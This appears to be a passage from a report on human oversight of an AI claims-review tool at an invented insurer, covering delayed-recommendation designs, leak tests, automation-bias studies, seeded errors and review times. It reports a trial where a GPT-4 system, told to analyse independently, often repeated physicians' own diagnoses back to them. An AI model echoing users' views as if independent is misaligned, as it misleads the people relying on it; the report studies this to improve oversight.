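| Recorded judgement first | She enters "approve" or "refuse", then sees the recommendation and may change her answer | She has an answer of her own to compare with the tool's | She enters anything to unlock the recommendation, or clings to her answer |
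| Timed wait | The recommendation appears 30 seconds after she opens the case | She starts to form a view because there is nothing else to do | She looks at her phone |
| On request | The recommendation appears only if she clicks for it | She may read advice that she asked for more critically | She clicks at once on every case |
| Minimum dwell time | The recommendation is visible from the start, but the decision buttons stay locked for 30 seconds | Confirming without reading saves her no time | She already knows the tool's answer and waits |

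A dwell time delays the decision but leaves the recommendation in view. The other designs rely on the order in which the reviewer sees the file and the recommendation. People who see an answer before working out their own tend to end up close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. If the reviewer reads the file first, the tool's answer can't be her starting point.

Showing reviewers the case data before the AI's recommendation may not be enough, however. In *Bias is persistent*, 308 laypeople applied a risk scale to a criminal case, and irrelevant information about the case biased their ratings. Arranging the information by its relevance to the prediction did not prevent this bias. The experiment did not include an AI recommendation, so it is only indirect evidence about automation bias.

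Recording a judgement before seeing the recommendation takes the reviewer more effort, and it could anchor her to her own answer. Once she has entered "refuse", she may defend it even when the tool correctly proposes to approve. If she instead compares the two answers, a correct recommendation should help her fix a mistake. An experiment therefore has to include correct recommendations as well as wrong ones, to test whether reviewers change their answer when the tool is right.

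Researchers often use this design to measure the influence of advice. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes the standard version, the judge-advisor system, in which people give an initial answer, see the advice and give a final answer. Comparing the two answers shows how often the advice changed people's minds, and in which direction. The insurer would get the same information from every case.

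Radiologists worked in this order from the late 1990s, when American clinics began using computer-aided detection programs that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. The radiologist was supposed to read the images without the marks, then switch them on and look again. The marks could raise new suspicions, but an area that had worried her on the first reading still needed follow-up even if the program had not marked it.

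The insurer could adopt a similar one-way rule. A reviewer who first decided to approve the scan could not switch to refusal because of a proposed refusal, but one who first decided to refuse it could still switch after seeing a proposed approval. This would protect the patient with the weak leg, provided the reviewer had read page four before making her first judgement, but it would also preserve every mistaken first approval.

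### Keeping the recommendation hidden

A delayed display fails if the reviewer can learn the recommendation early. To look for leaks, testers create two copies of a case that differ only in the tool's proposal. Until the recommendation is due to appear, everything the server sends to the reviewer should be the same for both:

output before display(case, "refuse") = output before display(case, "approve")

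Computer scientists call this property noninterference. A program can compare the two outputs character by character, ignoring parts that change on every visit, such as session codes. The comparison can reveal leaks that nobody thought to list, but testers still have to collect everything the reviewer can see.

| Possible leak | What the tester does | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Page data | Searches everything the server sent to the browser, including hidden parts of the page | It contains no recommendation, confidence figure or explanation |
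| Sort order | Swaps the recommendations on two queued cases | The queue keeps its order |
| Colours and icons | Compares screenshots of the two copies | They are identical |
| Notifications | Reads the emails, alerts and tab titles that each copy produces | None indicates what the tool proposed |
| Pre-filled fields | Checks the decision, payment limit, reason menu and draft letter | Each is empty or the same for both copies |
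| Length of the delay | Times the wait for each copy | The waits are equal |
| Other screens | Looks the case up in the search page and reports under the reviewer's login | The recommendation doesn't appear there either |

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues had to hide the AI's output in several places. Their software for reading X-rays showed the AI's confidence beside each possible finding, a red triangle beside each finding the AI had flagged, and another triangle beside the finding's category in the navigation bar. Participants who were to judge first saw none of these until they clicked a button. If the software had hidden only the confidence figures, participants could still have seen from the triangles what the AI had flagged.

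That software also set every answer to 0% and "no" by default. These defaults didn't reveal the AI's output, but a participant who overlooked a finding would have recorded "no" unintentionally. The insurer's field for the first judgement should start empty, and the server should reject a blank entry.

The server has to save the reviewer's first judgement before it sends the AI's recommendation, and reject any later change to that judgement. Testers can press the browser's back button after seeing the recommendation and submit a different first judgement, then try the same from a second window. They can also make the database fail just as the reviewer submits, to check that the recommendation stays hidden if the server can't save her judgement. When she closes a case and reopens it, her original judgement should still be there. If a colleague takes over the case, the colleague should record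 their own judgement before seeing hers or the recommendation.

Timers belong on the server too, because the reviewer controls her browser. Testers should set the laptop's clock forward, block the page's scripts, and send a decision directly to the server after five seconds. The server should refuse it until its own timer reaches 30 seconds. Testers should then open ten cases in ten windows. If all ten timers run at once, the reviewer can clear all ten cases after one wait, an average of three seconds each. The server can prevent this by counting time for only one case at a time. If new notes arrive during the wait, the timer should restart.

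The AI must also not see the reviewer's answer before giving its own. Otherwise, she may get her own opinion back and mistake it for independent support. This happened in the trial reported in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), where physicians diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group answered first, then pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The preprint, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), quotes an instruction telling the model to complete its own analysis "BEFORE making any consideration of the physician's input".

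The model often failed to follow the instruction. The researchers sampled 29 cases from each group, matched by case. The model's output included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen the physician's answers, and in 3% when it had not.

A prompt is therefore not a reliable barrier. The insurer's tool should produce and store its recommendation before the reviewer opens the case, and testers can confirm this from the time stamps. They should also add notes to the file after she records her judgement, so that the tool processes the file again, and check that its logged input doesn't include her judgement. If the tool has to run after she records her judgement, testers can enter opposite judgements on copies of the same file and compare the recommendations. A language model's answers vary even when the input is the same, so testers would need perhaps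 50 runs for each judgement.

### When the recommendation is wrong

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three of the designs. Its 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a similar-tasting replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others saw them after a 30-second wait, after recording their own answer, or only on request. The table gives the share of answers that identified the right ingredient.

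| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Suggestion delayed or on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, seeing its suggestion at once lowered participants' scores by 41 percentage points compared with having no AI. The three forcing designs narrowed that gap by 19 points. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three, so the experiment gives the insurer no reason to prefer a recorded judgement to a simple wait, though it may have been too small to detect a difference.

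*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) provides the strongest support for recording a judgement before seeing the recommendation. Yan randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university to judge first, see the recommendation first, or work without AI, and analysed the results of 218. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, participants chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and completed the work. An expert panel considered silence alone too little evidence of low engagement. The misleading recommendation was to call on students at random, on the assumption that the quiet student had low engagement.

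Half of the recommendations were misleading. On those, participants who judged first chose the experts' plan and reason 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the recommendation first. Their odds of a correct answer were 1.91 times as high (95% confidence interval, 1.41 to 2.59). They also copied the misleading recommendation completely in 25.8% of cases, compared with 46.8% for the other group. They did about as well as the group without AI, so judging first seems to have removed most of the harm.

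The study has weaknesses. Yan did not register the analysis plan in advance or conceal the assignment to groups, and the same panel approved both the answers and the recommendations. The procedures also differed in more than order, because only participants who saw the recommendation first got a prompt to reread the scenario before their final answer. That prompt should have helped them, however, so it probably doesn't explain why they did worse.

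Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, found no such protection. Their 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students and the rest physicians, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but its accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally 0% in the following sets of ten. In the last set, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

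Half of the participants classified each recording before seeing the AI's answer. Over the whole session, they did about as well as those who saw the AI's answer first. In the last block, they got 52% right, compared with 65% for the other group. The researchers had predicted the opposite. With 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, the standard error of that gap is about seven points, so the gap in the last block could be due to chance. The experiment is better evidence that judging first didn't help than that it did harm.

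### What happens to the first answer

The heart-sound experiment also counts against the prediction that people cling to their first answer. There were only two possible classifications, and the AI was wrong every time in the last block, so anyone who switched to its answer gave up a correct one. Participants became less confident in their first answers during the session, although those answers did not become significantly less accurate. Only 12.5% of all participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96% figure led people to question their own judgement instead of the AI's.

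Fogliato and colleagues found quite different behavior among 19 veterinary radiologists, who read 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 findings each one showed. The eight who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's. They revised 5% of the answers on which they and the AI disagreed. The AI was more accurate than they were (94% against 90%), so they probably should have changed more. They seem to have clung to their first answers, although experienced specialists may have had good reasons to trust themselves on some findings.

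Yan's trainee teachers were more willing to learn from correct advice. When the recommendation was right, the judge-first group changed 19.5% of its answers from wrong to right, and 65.2% of its final answers were right. This means at most 54.3% of its first answers were wrong, so the group corrected at least a third of its mistakes.

People's confidence may explain part of the difference. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 answers from 27 people who had initially disagreed with an AI. Each additional point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's answer. The analysis was post hoc and the sample is small, but the result is consistent with the findings for both the confident specialists and the wavering listeners.

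The insurer could therefore record the reviewer's confidence with her first judgement and let her enter "can't tell yet", because she may end up defending a guess if the form forces her to choose. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which people without a financial incentive suspended judgement about 35% of the time when they had no AI advice and 1% of the time when they had it. So a reviewer's doubt may be easiest to record before she sees the recommendation.

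### When the recommendation is right

A delay could make reviewers more sceptical of every recommendation, including the right ones. The averages that Buçinca and colleagues report imply that participants identified the right ingredient in roughly 72% of meals when they saw a correct suggestion at once and 67% when they saw it after a delay. The researchers didn't test this difference, but it would explain why results across all meals barely changed.

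The X-ray study shows a similar pattern. On the findings that radiologists dispute least, those who saw the AI's output from the start were right 96% of the time when the AI was right and 62% when it was wrong. Those who judged first were right 94% and 66% of the time, respectively. In Yan's study, judging first made no significant difference when the recommendation was correct, but the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.60 to 1.13, so a real loss is possible.

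Everett and colleagues' trial mainly tested the effect of good advice, because the researchers planted no errors. Seventy American physicians had an hour to diagnose up to six cases, and graders scored their diagnoses, evidence and next steps. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first averaged 85%. Those who answered first averaged 75% before consulting the AI and 82% after. The 3.0-point difference between the groups' final scores was not significant (confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the trial could reliably detect only differences of about ten points or more.

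Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (confidence interval, 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts of the score most likely to affect a patient. Anchoring on a good adviser may be useful. Another possible explanation is that the model repeated the diagnoses of physicians who gave theirs first, which left them with fewer new ideas. A trial that stored the AI's analysis before physicians entered their diagnoses could separate these explanations. The researchers call their results exploratory.

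The insurer's tool is right much more often than the AIs in most of these experiments, so a drop in reviewers' agreement with it does more harm. With 50 wrong recommendations and 950 right ones a day, raising the hit rate by one percentage point prevents 0.5 wrong decisions a day, while raising the false alarm rate by one point causes 9.5. A delay therefore reduces the total number of wrong decisions only if it adds more than 19 points to the hit rate for every point it adds to the false alarm rate.

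Suppose a delay raises the hit rate from 60% to 76%, a gain about as large as Yan's, and leaves the false alarm rate at 2%. Wrong decisions then fall from 39 a day to 31. If the false alarm rate also rises to 3%, the total is between 40 and 41, slightly more than before. In an experiment where half the recommendations are wrong, the same increases in both rates would look like a clear success. The insurer may still want the delay if it considers a missed error ten times as harmful as a mistaken override, because a two-point rise in the hit rate would then make up for a one-point rise in the false alarm rate.

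### Why the results differ

| Study | Participants and task | What they learned about the AI's reliability | Share of AI answers that were wrong | Effect of seeing them later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues | 199 online participants, meals | An explanation with each suggestion | 25% | More right answers when the AI was wrong, no overall difference |
| Fogliato and colleagues | 19 veterinary radiologists, X-rays | Its confidence in each finding | 6% | Less agreement with the AI, whether right or wrong |
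| Everett and colleagues | 70 physicians, written cases | A reminder that it could make errors | No planted errors | No overall difference, lower scores on diagnosis and next steps |
| Yan | 218 trainee teachers, classroom scenarios | Nothing about which recommendations were wrong | 50% | More right answers when the AI was wrong |
| Schlicker and colleagues | 48 physicians and medical students, heart sounds | 96% accuracy in validation | 50%, rising from 10% to 100% | No benefit |

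One plausible explanation is that a first judgement helps when the person can point to evidence that settles the question. The photograph showed the ingredients, and the scenario mentioned the student's notes. A participant who had already found this evidence could see when the AI contradicted it. A faint murmur is less definite, and someone who is told that the recording is normal may decide that she imagined it. The insurer's case is closer to that of Yan's participants, because the reviewer can check whether the note on page four mentions weakness in the leg.

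Her knowledge of the tool could work against this. The insurer's tool is right 95% of the time, and a reviewer who knows that may defer to it, as the listeners apparently did. In Schlicker and colleagues' experiment, participants still had the accuracy figure in mind after it had stopped being true. An insurer that quotes an accuracy figure should at least be sure it's current.

Expertise and the seriousness of the case probably matter as well. When the AI flagged a finding that needed no urgent care, radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported the finding 76% of the time, compared with 65% for those who judged first. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the results. They suggest that the radiologists put more effort into critical findings, in which case a delay may add little where reviewers are already careful.

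The studies also measured different outcomes. The clearest effect on the radiologists was that they agreed with the AI less often, but their accuracy did not change significantly. Because the five studies also differ in task, participants and error rate, comparing them can suggest explanations but can't confirm any.

### Time and dislike

Judging first doesn't always take longer. The two groups of radiologists averaged 189 and 191 seconds per X-ray, although individual speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a real difference. In the trial with physicians, cases took an average of 631 seconds when the AI answered first and 688 when it answered second, a difference that wasn't significant. But six of the 43 physicians who were supposed to answer first didn't always follow the procedure. Some pasted in the case without their own answers. Without those six, the average for physicians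 who were supposed to answer first was 723 seconds, significantly longer (by 15%) than with the AI first.

If the insurer's reviews slowed by 15%, each case would take about 42 seconds longer, and each reviewer would need 70 more minutes to finish 100 cases. The insurer would have to hire one or two more people. A 30-second wait adds at most 50 minutes per reviewer, and almost none if she reads the file while she waits.

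Users also tend to dislike these steps. Participants in the meal experiment rated the forcing designs as more complex than the immediate display (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). When the AI was wrong, people did best in the designs they liked and trusted least. The radiologists who judged first found the AI less useful. At the insurer, reviewers who resent the step might enter "refuse" on every case just to reveal the recommendation.

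However, the exercise that reviewers find most helpful isn't always the one that reduces overreliance the most. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance the most and didn't increase mental effort, but participants thought imagining a changed step in the plan was more helpful.

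More effort doesn't guarantee better checking either. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people talked to an AI that steered them towards particular choices, such as a more expensive hotel with a lower rating. A warning at the right moment reduced the share of recommendations they followed from 72% to 54%. When they had to write a reply to the warning, the share was 63%, which didn't differ significantly from either figure. The experiment didn't test delaying recommendations, but its results are a reason to start with the version of a step that takes the least effort.

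The delay may also help some reviewers more than others. Buçinca and colleagues divided their participants by how much they enjoyed mental effort. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among those who enjoyed it more. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. If the same held at the insurer, the delay would do the least for reviewers who enjoy mental effort less, and they are the ones who most need help.

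Buçinca and colleagues suggest saving the forcing steps for the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision. The insurer could choose those cases by something the reviewer can already see, such as the type of request, and delay the recommendation on every back scan. If it delayed only proposed refusals, which do the most harm when they are wrong, reviewers would soon learn that a delay means "refuse". Delaying only low-confidence cases would reveal the AI's confidence in the same way.

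None of these experiments tested a minimum dwell time with the recommendation in view. In the meal experiment, participants couldn't see the suggestion during the 30-second wait. A minimum dwell time is easy to build and enforce, but there is little reason to expect it to reduce anchoring on an answer already on the screen. It also makes review times less informative, because even a reviewer who reads nothing will be recorded as spending at least the minimum time on the case.

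### A trial that would settle the matter

A decisive trial would separate order, time and commitment, which most of the existing experiments vary together. It would randomly assign professional reviewers to five groups:

- The recommendation appears at once.
- The recommendation appears at once, but reviewers can't decide for 60 seconds.
- The recommendation appears after 60 seconds, and reviewers can decide only then.
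- The recommendation appears after reviewers record a judgement, which they can do only after 60 seconds.
- Reviewers never see a recommendation.

Comparing the second group with the third would show whether order matters when the minimum time is the same. Comparing the third with the fourth would show whether recording a judgement has any effect beyond that of waiting. The group without recommendations would show how many errors come from the recommendation and how many from the difficulty of the case. Half the reviewers in each of the other groups would learn the tool's measured accuracy, to test whether knowing it undermines a first judgement.

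The reviewers would work through closed requests with known answers, at their usual pace and over several weeks. About one recommendation in ten would be wrong, which is twice the insurer's real error rate but much closer to it than in Yan's study, where half were wrong. The software would store every recommendation in advance and pass the leak tests before the trial began. Researchers would report the hit rate, the false alarm rate and the time per case for each group, and weight the first two by the tool's real error rate.

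The false alarm rate determines the size of the trial. Detecting a rise in the hit rate from 60% to 70% takes about 360 wrong recommendations per group, but detecting a rise in the false alarm rate from 2% to 3%, which could cancel the whole benefit, takes about 3,800 correct recommendations per group. Each group would probably need more cases than this, and dozens of reviewers, because judgements by the same reviewer are not independent. Several insurers would therefore have to run the trial together.

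## Can planted errors and review times show whether reviewers catch mistakes?

A trial run by several insurers could show which screen design works best, but it couldn't show whether one insurer's ten reviewers caught last week's wrong refusals. The insurer's daily records don't show this either, because nobody knows which recommendations were wrong until somebody checks. The insurer can test its reviewers by planting cases with known answers in their queue. It can also look at how long reviews take, though it will learn less from that. Counting overrides is easier than either method but can be badly misleading.

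### What the override rate leaves out

Suppose *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *h* is a reviewer's hit rate and *f* is her false alarm rate. Then:

override rate = *e* · *h* + (1 − *e*) · *f*

The first part counts the wrong recommendations she rejects, and the second counts the right ones. Two reviewers can reach nearly the same total in opposite ways. The insurer's tool is wrong in 5% of cases.

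| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 20% |
| False alarm rate | 2% | 5% |
| Override rate | 5.9% | 5.75% |
| Wrong decisions per 1,000 cases | 29 | 88 |

The tool would make 50 wrong decisions on its own, so reviewer A prevents many errors and reviewer B adds more than she prevents. Each overrides about six cases a day, so a manager who looked only at that number would think they were equally good. The low override rates in Spanish policing and Catalan prisons are ambiguous for the same reason.

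Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. If reviewer A's override rate rises from 5.9% to 8%, the tool's error rate may have gone up to 7.7%, or she may have started rejecting 4.2% of correct recommendations instead of 2%. The insurer should repair the tool in the first case and talk to the reviewer in the second.

Once the insurer has measured *h* and *f* separately, the override rate becomes useful, because the formula also works backwards:

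*e* = (override rate − *f*) ÷ (*h* − *f*)

With a hit rate of 60%, a false alarm rate of 2% and an override rate of 4.9%, the tool's error rate is 5%. If the override rate rises to 7.8% while reviewers perform as before, the tool's error rate has doubled to 10%. The insurer would get this warning without waiting for a panel to recheck files. The calculation fails if reviewers are better at catching planted errors than real ones, or if the hit rate is so close to the false alarm rate that small mistakes in either make the result unreliable.

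### Sensitivity and suspicion

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as a problem of signal detection. In signal detection theory, each case gives the reviewer some evidence that the recommendation is wrong, and she rejects it when the evidence passes a threshold. Her **sensitivity** is how well she can tell wrong recommendations from right ones. Her **response bias** is how much evidence she wants before she rejects one. The usual measures are:

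sensitivity: *d′* = z(*h*) − z(*f*)

response bias: *c* = −½ · [z(*h*) + z(*f*)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A reviewer who guesses has a sensitivity of 0. Reviewer A has a sensitivity of 2.9 and reviewer B has 0.8.

The distinction between sensitivity and bias matters when the insurer chooses a remedy. Its average reviewer, with a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 2%, has a sensitivity of 2.3 and a bias of 0.9. Suppose an email warning her not to trust the tool too much halves her bias but leaves her sensitivity unchanged. Her hit rate rises to 76%, but her false alarm rate also rises, to about 5.5%. Across 1,000 cases, the reviewers now make 64 wrong decisions instead of 39. An insurer that measured only hit rates would miss this increase.

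To raise sensitivity, the insurer has to help reviewers find and understand the evidence. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI*, overseers can monitor successfully only if they can detect the relevant cues, and poor attention, motivation or training can prevent this. A reviewer who never reaches page four gets no evidence from it, however suspicious she is. An index of every new symptom in the file might help her more than any warning.

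These formulas assume that the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for right recommendations and one for wrong ones. Real cases may not fit that pattern, so the insurer should report the hit rate and false alarm rate, and use *d′* only to help interpret them.

### Planting a wrong recommendation

The insurer could measure the hit rate by having a panel recheck finished cases. On an average day, its reviewers confirm 951 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong, so the panel would have to read about 2,400 files to find 50 missed errors. Seeded cases avoid this search because the insurer knows where the errors are before the reviewer starts.

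The planted errors should resemble those the tool really makes. The best source is closed requests in which a panel or a successful appeal showed the recommendation to be wrong. If two-thirds of the tool's known errors come from overlooked notes and one-third from misread guidelines, the planted errors should have the same mixture, and they should include hard cases. Closed requests won't supply kinds of error that nobody has noticed, so the panel should occasionally read a random sample of confirmed cases to look for new ones.

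Next, the insurer has to disguise the seeded cases. Staff change the names, dates and other details that could identify the patient, and put each case in the ordinary queue at an ordinary time. The imaginary patient needs a membership number that works when the reviewer looks it up. If the reviewer sends the physician a question, somebody has to answer it. To check the disguise, testers can give a colleague 100 cases, half of them seeded, and ask which are which. Guessing would give about 50 correct answers, so a score above 60 suggests that the seeded cases are recognizable.

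A seeded refusal must never reach anyone. The review gate should save the reviewer's decision as usual, then check a list hidden from reviewers and hold the letter if the case is seeded. Testers should send a seeded case down every path they tried in the bypass tests and check that no letter, payment or entry in a physician's record results. The insurer must also leave these cases out of its ordinary statistics and any data it uses to retrain the tool. If a real case ends up on the list by mistake, its letter will be held too, and the patient will wait for an answer that never comes. A daily check that every case on the list belongs to an imaginary patient would catch this. Planting a wrong recommendation in a real patient's case is riskier still, and it is unnecessary because testers can use closed requests instead.

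The insurer needs to write down the scoring rules beforehand. A reviewer who rejects the proposed refusal but grants the wrong scan has noticed a problem without solving it. A reviewer who sends the case to a specialist may have prevented the error, or may send every difficult case to a specialist. The simplest solution is to report the share of wrong recommendations that each reviewer corrected, the share passed on to someone else, and the share confirmed.

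The last step is to tell reviewers which errors they missed, because the evidence suggests that they may not learn this from experience. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) analysed the decisions of 105 physicians who each saw 60 imaginary patients with an imaginary disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new treatment and the other half as less sensitive. The treatment actually worked equally well in both groups, with 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovering. The physicians learned after every decision whether the patient had recovered, but they still treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated the treatment's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct rating was 50 for both.

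Part of the problem was probably that physicians gave the treatment to fewer patients with the unfavourable label and so saw fewer of them recover. The insurer's reviewers learn even less, because they rarely hear what happened to a patient they refused. After a seeded case, however, the insurer can tell a reviewer that the recommendation was wrong and show her the note on page four. The physicians never got such an explanation, and it may well work better than having people infer the tool's faults from outcomes. Immediate feedback is best for learning, but it also reveals that the case was seeded, and she may tell her colleagues. The insurer could instead wait until everyone has seen the case before discussing it with the whole team.

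### Obvious errors and rare ones

Some organisations already plant errors in live work. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2025) describes software that drafts police reports from the audio recorded by officers' body cameras. A police force can set it to insert "obvious errors", such as an international spy network made up of highly trained squirrels, which the officer must delete before copying or submitting the report.

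An officer who deletes the squirrels has at least looked over the text, but this doesn't show that she would notice a plausible mistake. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2024) points out that drafts can contain invented details and transcription errors from unclear audio. To test whether officers catch those, a tester would have to plant a wrong street name or swap two speakers.

Axon's feature is also a hard stop that doesn't measure how well officers catch errors. The audit entries in the guide record who requested a draft and who signed for it, but not how many planted errors the officer overlooked at first. A police force can't work out afterwards which real errors its officers corrected, because the software keeps neither the original draft nor later versions, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group (EFF, 2025). EFF also reports that, at least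 three times, a bug let officers bypass the safeguards against submitting unread reports, so planted errors need bypass tests as much as any other check.

Another of Axon's settings requires officers to change a minimum share of the draft's words, from 10% to 40%. Moving words around counts as a change, but deleting a planted error does not. Officers must alter even an accurate draft, so the setting encourages the equivalent of false alarms.

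Airport security has a better model, threat image projection, which adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. After the screener has reacted or let the bag pass, the machine displays a notice that the image was a test, so nobody delays the passenger over a fake threat. The machine also records which images she caught and which she missed.

Screeners need such images partly because real bombs are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered computer images for tools. They missed about 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only one image in 100 did. People tend to stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything. The size of the effect could be quite different at the insurer, because reading a medical file for several minutes is a different task from looking for a shape in a picture, but it would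 be surprising if the effect disappeared.

If the effect holds for files, a test in which half the recommendations are wrong will overestimate how many errors reviewers catch in daily work. Two seeded cases a week would avoid this problem. A reviewer handles 500 real cases a week, about 25 of them with wrong recommendations, so two more would raise the error rate she sees only from 5% to 5.4%. The insurer might also plant many more to keep reviewers alert, which could be worthwhile, but the hit rate it measured would then hold only while it kept planting them. It should also repeat the measurement after any upgrade that makes the tool more accurate, since reviewers may get worse at catching errors as errors become rarer.

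British guidance mentions planted errors only briefly. The ICO's audit guidance lists "mystery shopping" as an option for organisations. The exercise supplies deliberately misleading information "if the human disagrees with the AI", to make sure that the reviewer's input is meaningful. This seems to test whether reviewers can be persuaded to drop a correct objection. That would be useful, but it would miss reviewers who never object, the ones seeded cases are meant to find.

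### How many seeded cases are enough

If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their measured hit rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%. Even reviewers who catch 30 out of 30 could be missing nearly 10% of errors, because a team with that miss rate would catch all 30 about 4% of the time.

If each reviewer sees two planted errors a week, one reviewer takes 25 weeks to see 50 of them, and all ten together take two and a half weeks. The insurer can therefore measure the team every month, but it can judge an individual only about twice a year, and not very precisely.

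Rankings are especially unreliable. Suppose all ten reviewers have the same true hit rate of 60%, and each has seen 50 planted errors. By chance alone, the best will typically score around 71% and the worst around 49%. A manager who gave the first a bonus and sent the second for retraining would be responding to luck. The retrained reviewer would probably score higher next time even if the training had no effect, which would make the training look effective.

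Measuring the false alarm rate this way would take far more cases. With a false alarm rate of 2%, a reviewer who sees 50 planted cases with right recommendations will reject only one on average. The insurer can get this figure from real work instead. The reviewers make 49 overrides a day, and a panel can recheck ten of them at random. If the daily samples average four mistaken overrides, then reviewers wrongly reject about 20 of roughly 950 right recommendations a day, a false alarm rate of about 2%. The insurer should still plant some cases with right recommendations, or reviewers will learn that an unusual-looking case always contains an error.

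Rechecking real work also tests whether planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If reviewers really catch 60% of errors and the tool is wrong 5% of the time, about 2.1% of the recommendations they confirm should be wrong. If a panel rechecks 1,000 confirmed cases and finds 40 errors instead of about 21, either the tool has got worse or the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones.

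### A test on a simulated ward

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports a fuller version of the kind of empirical test that Langer, Lazar and Baum recommend. The researchers put 38 intensive-care physicians, one at a time, in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for the next hour. The physician then saw an AI's recommendation and could revise the doses. Finally, the researchers asked whether the physician would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

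The researchers had written all the recommendations themselves. Two of the six were unsafe, with doses far too high or far too low. The first patient's recommendation was always safe, to establish some trust in the AI.

Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (95% confidence interval, 75% to 91%) and 29% of the safe ones (21% to 37%). The abstract's figure of 92% for rejecting unsafe advice is higher because it also counts physicians who asked for a senior colleague's opinion instead of stopping the recommendation. A senior colleague, if available, would probably have stopped most of these. The 83% figure may be more realistic at night on a busy ward.

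The 83% in this experiment is probably higher than it would be in practice. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that the extreme doses may have made the errors easier to catch. One recommendation in three was unsafe, there was no time pressure, and the physicians knew that nobody had yet tested the AI prospectively on patients. They also made only six decisions each, so the study can't show how well reviewers catch errors after hundreds of decisions.

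That 83% isn't directly comparable with the insurer's 60%, because the physicians also had a false alarm rate of 29%. Their sensitivity is only about 1.5, compared with 2.3 for the insurer's reviewers. If the insurer's staff behaved like these physicians, they would catch 41 or 42 of the day's 50 errors but overturn about 275 correct recommendations. However, "false alarm" isn't quite the right term for stopping a safe dose. Nobody knows the best doses in sepsis, and the physicians' own first choices varied widely for the same patient, so many of them may have stopped a safe recommendation because they preferred another safe one. The same behaviour would be harder to defend at the insurer, where the policy usually determines the right answer.

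Eye-tracking glasses, which worked for 19 of the physicians, showed that they looked at the AI's screen about 37% more often when its recommendation was unsafe. They did not look significantly more at the AI's explanations, or go back to the chart and the monitor to find out what was wrong. Since they had already chosen their own doses, they may have just noticed that the AI's were far off. That comparison would work for a wildly wrong dose, but probably less well for a plausible refusal that only one line on page four contradicts.

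The researchers also tested whether physicians who had decided correctly would keep their decision when challenged. In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. Two physicians, both junior, gave in and let an unsafe recommendation through. That is too few to estimate how common this is, but the insurer could adapt the method by having a supervisor question a reviewer's correct override of a seeded case to see whether she withdraws it.

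### What review times can prove

The best-known figure about review times comes from Cigna, a large American health insurer. The news organisation ProPublica obtained internal documents about software that compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and procedures the company accepted for it. When the two didn't match, the claim went to a company doctor for denial. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At the invented insurer's pace of 4.8 minutes a case, they would have taken 24,000 hours.

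Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors did not see patient records and signed the denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one said. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was designed to speed up payment for routine screenings and that it was incorrect to describe its doctors as rejecting claims without examining them, but it declined to give further details. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that members of Cigna's plans asked a federal court in California on 30 October 2026 to let them sue over the denials as a class of 3 million.

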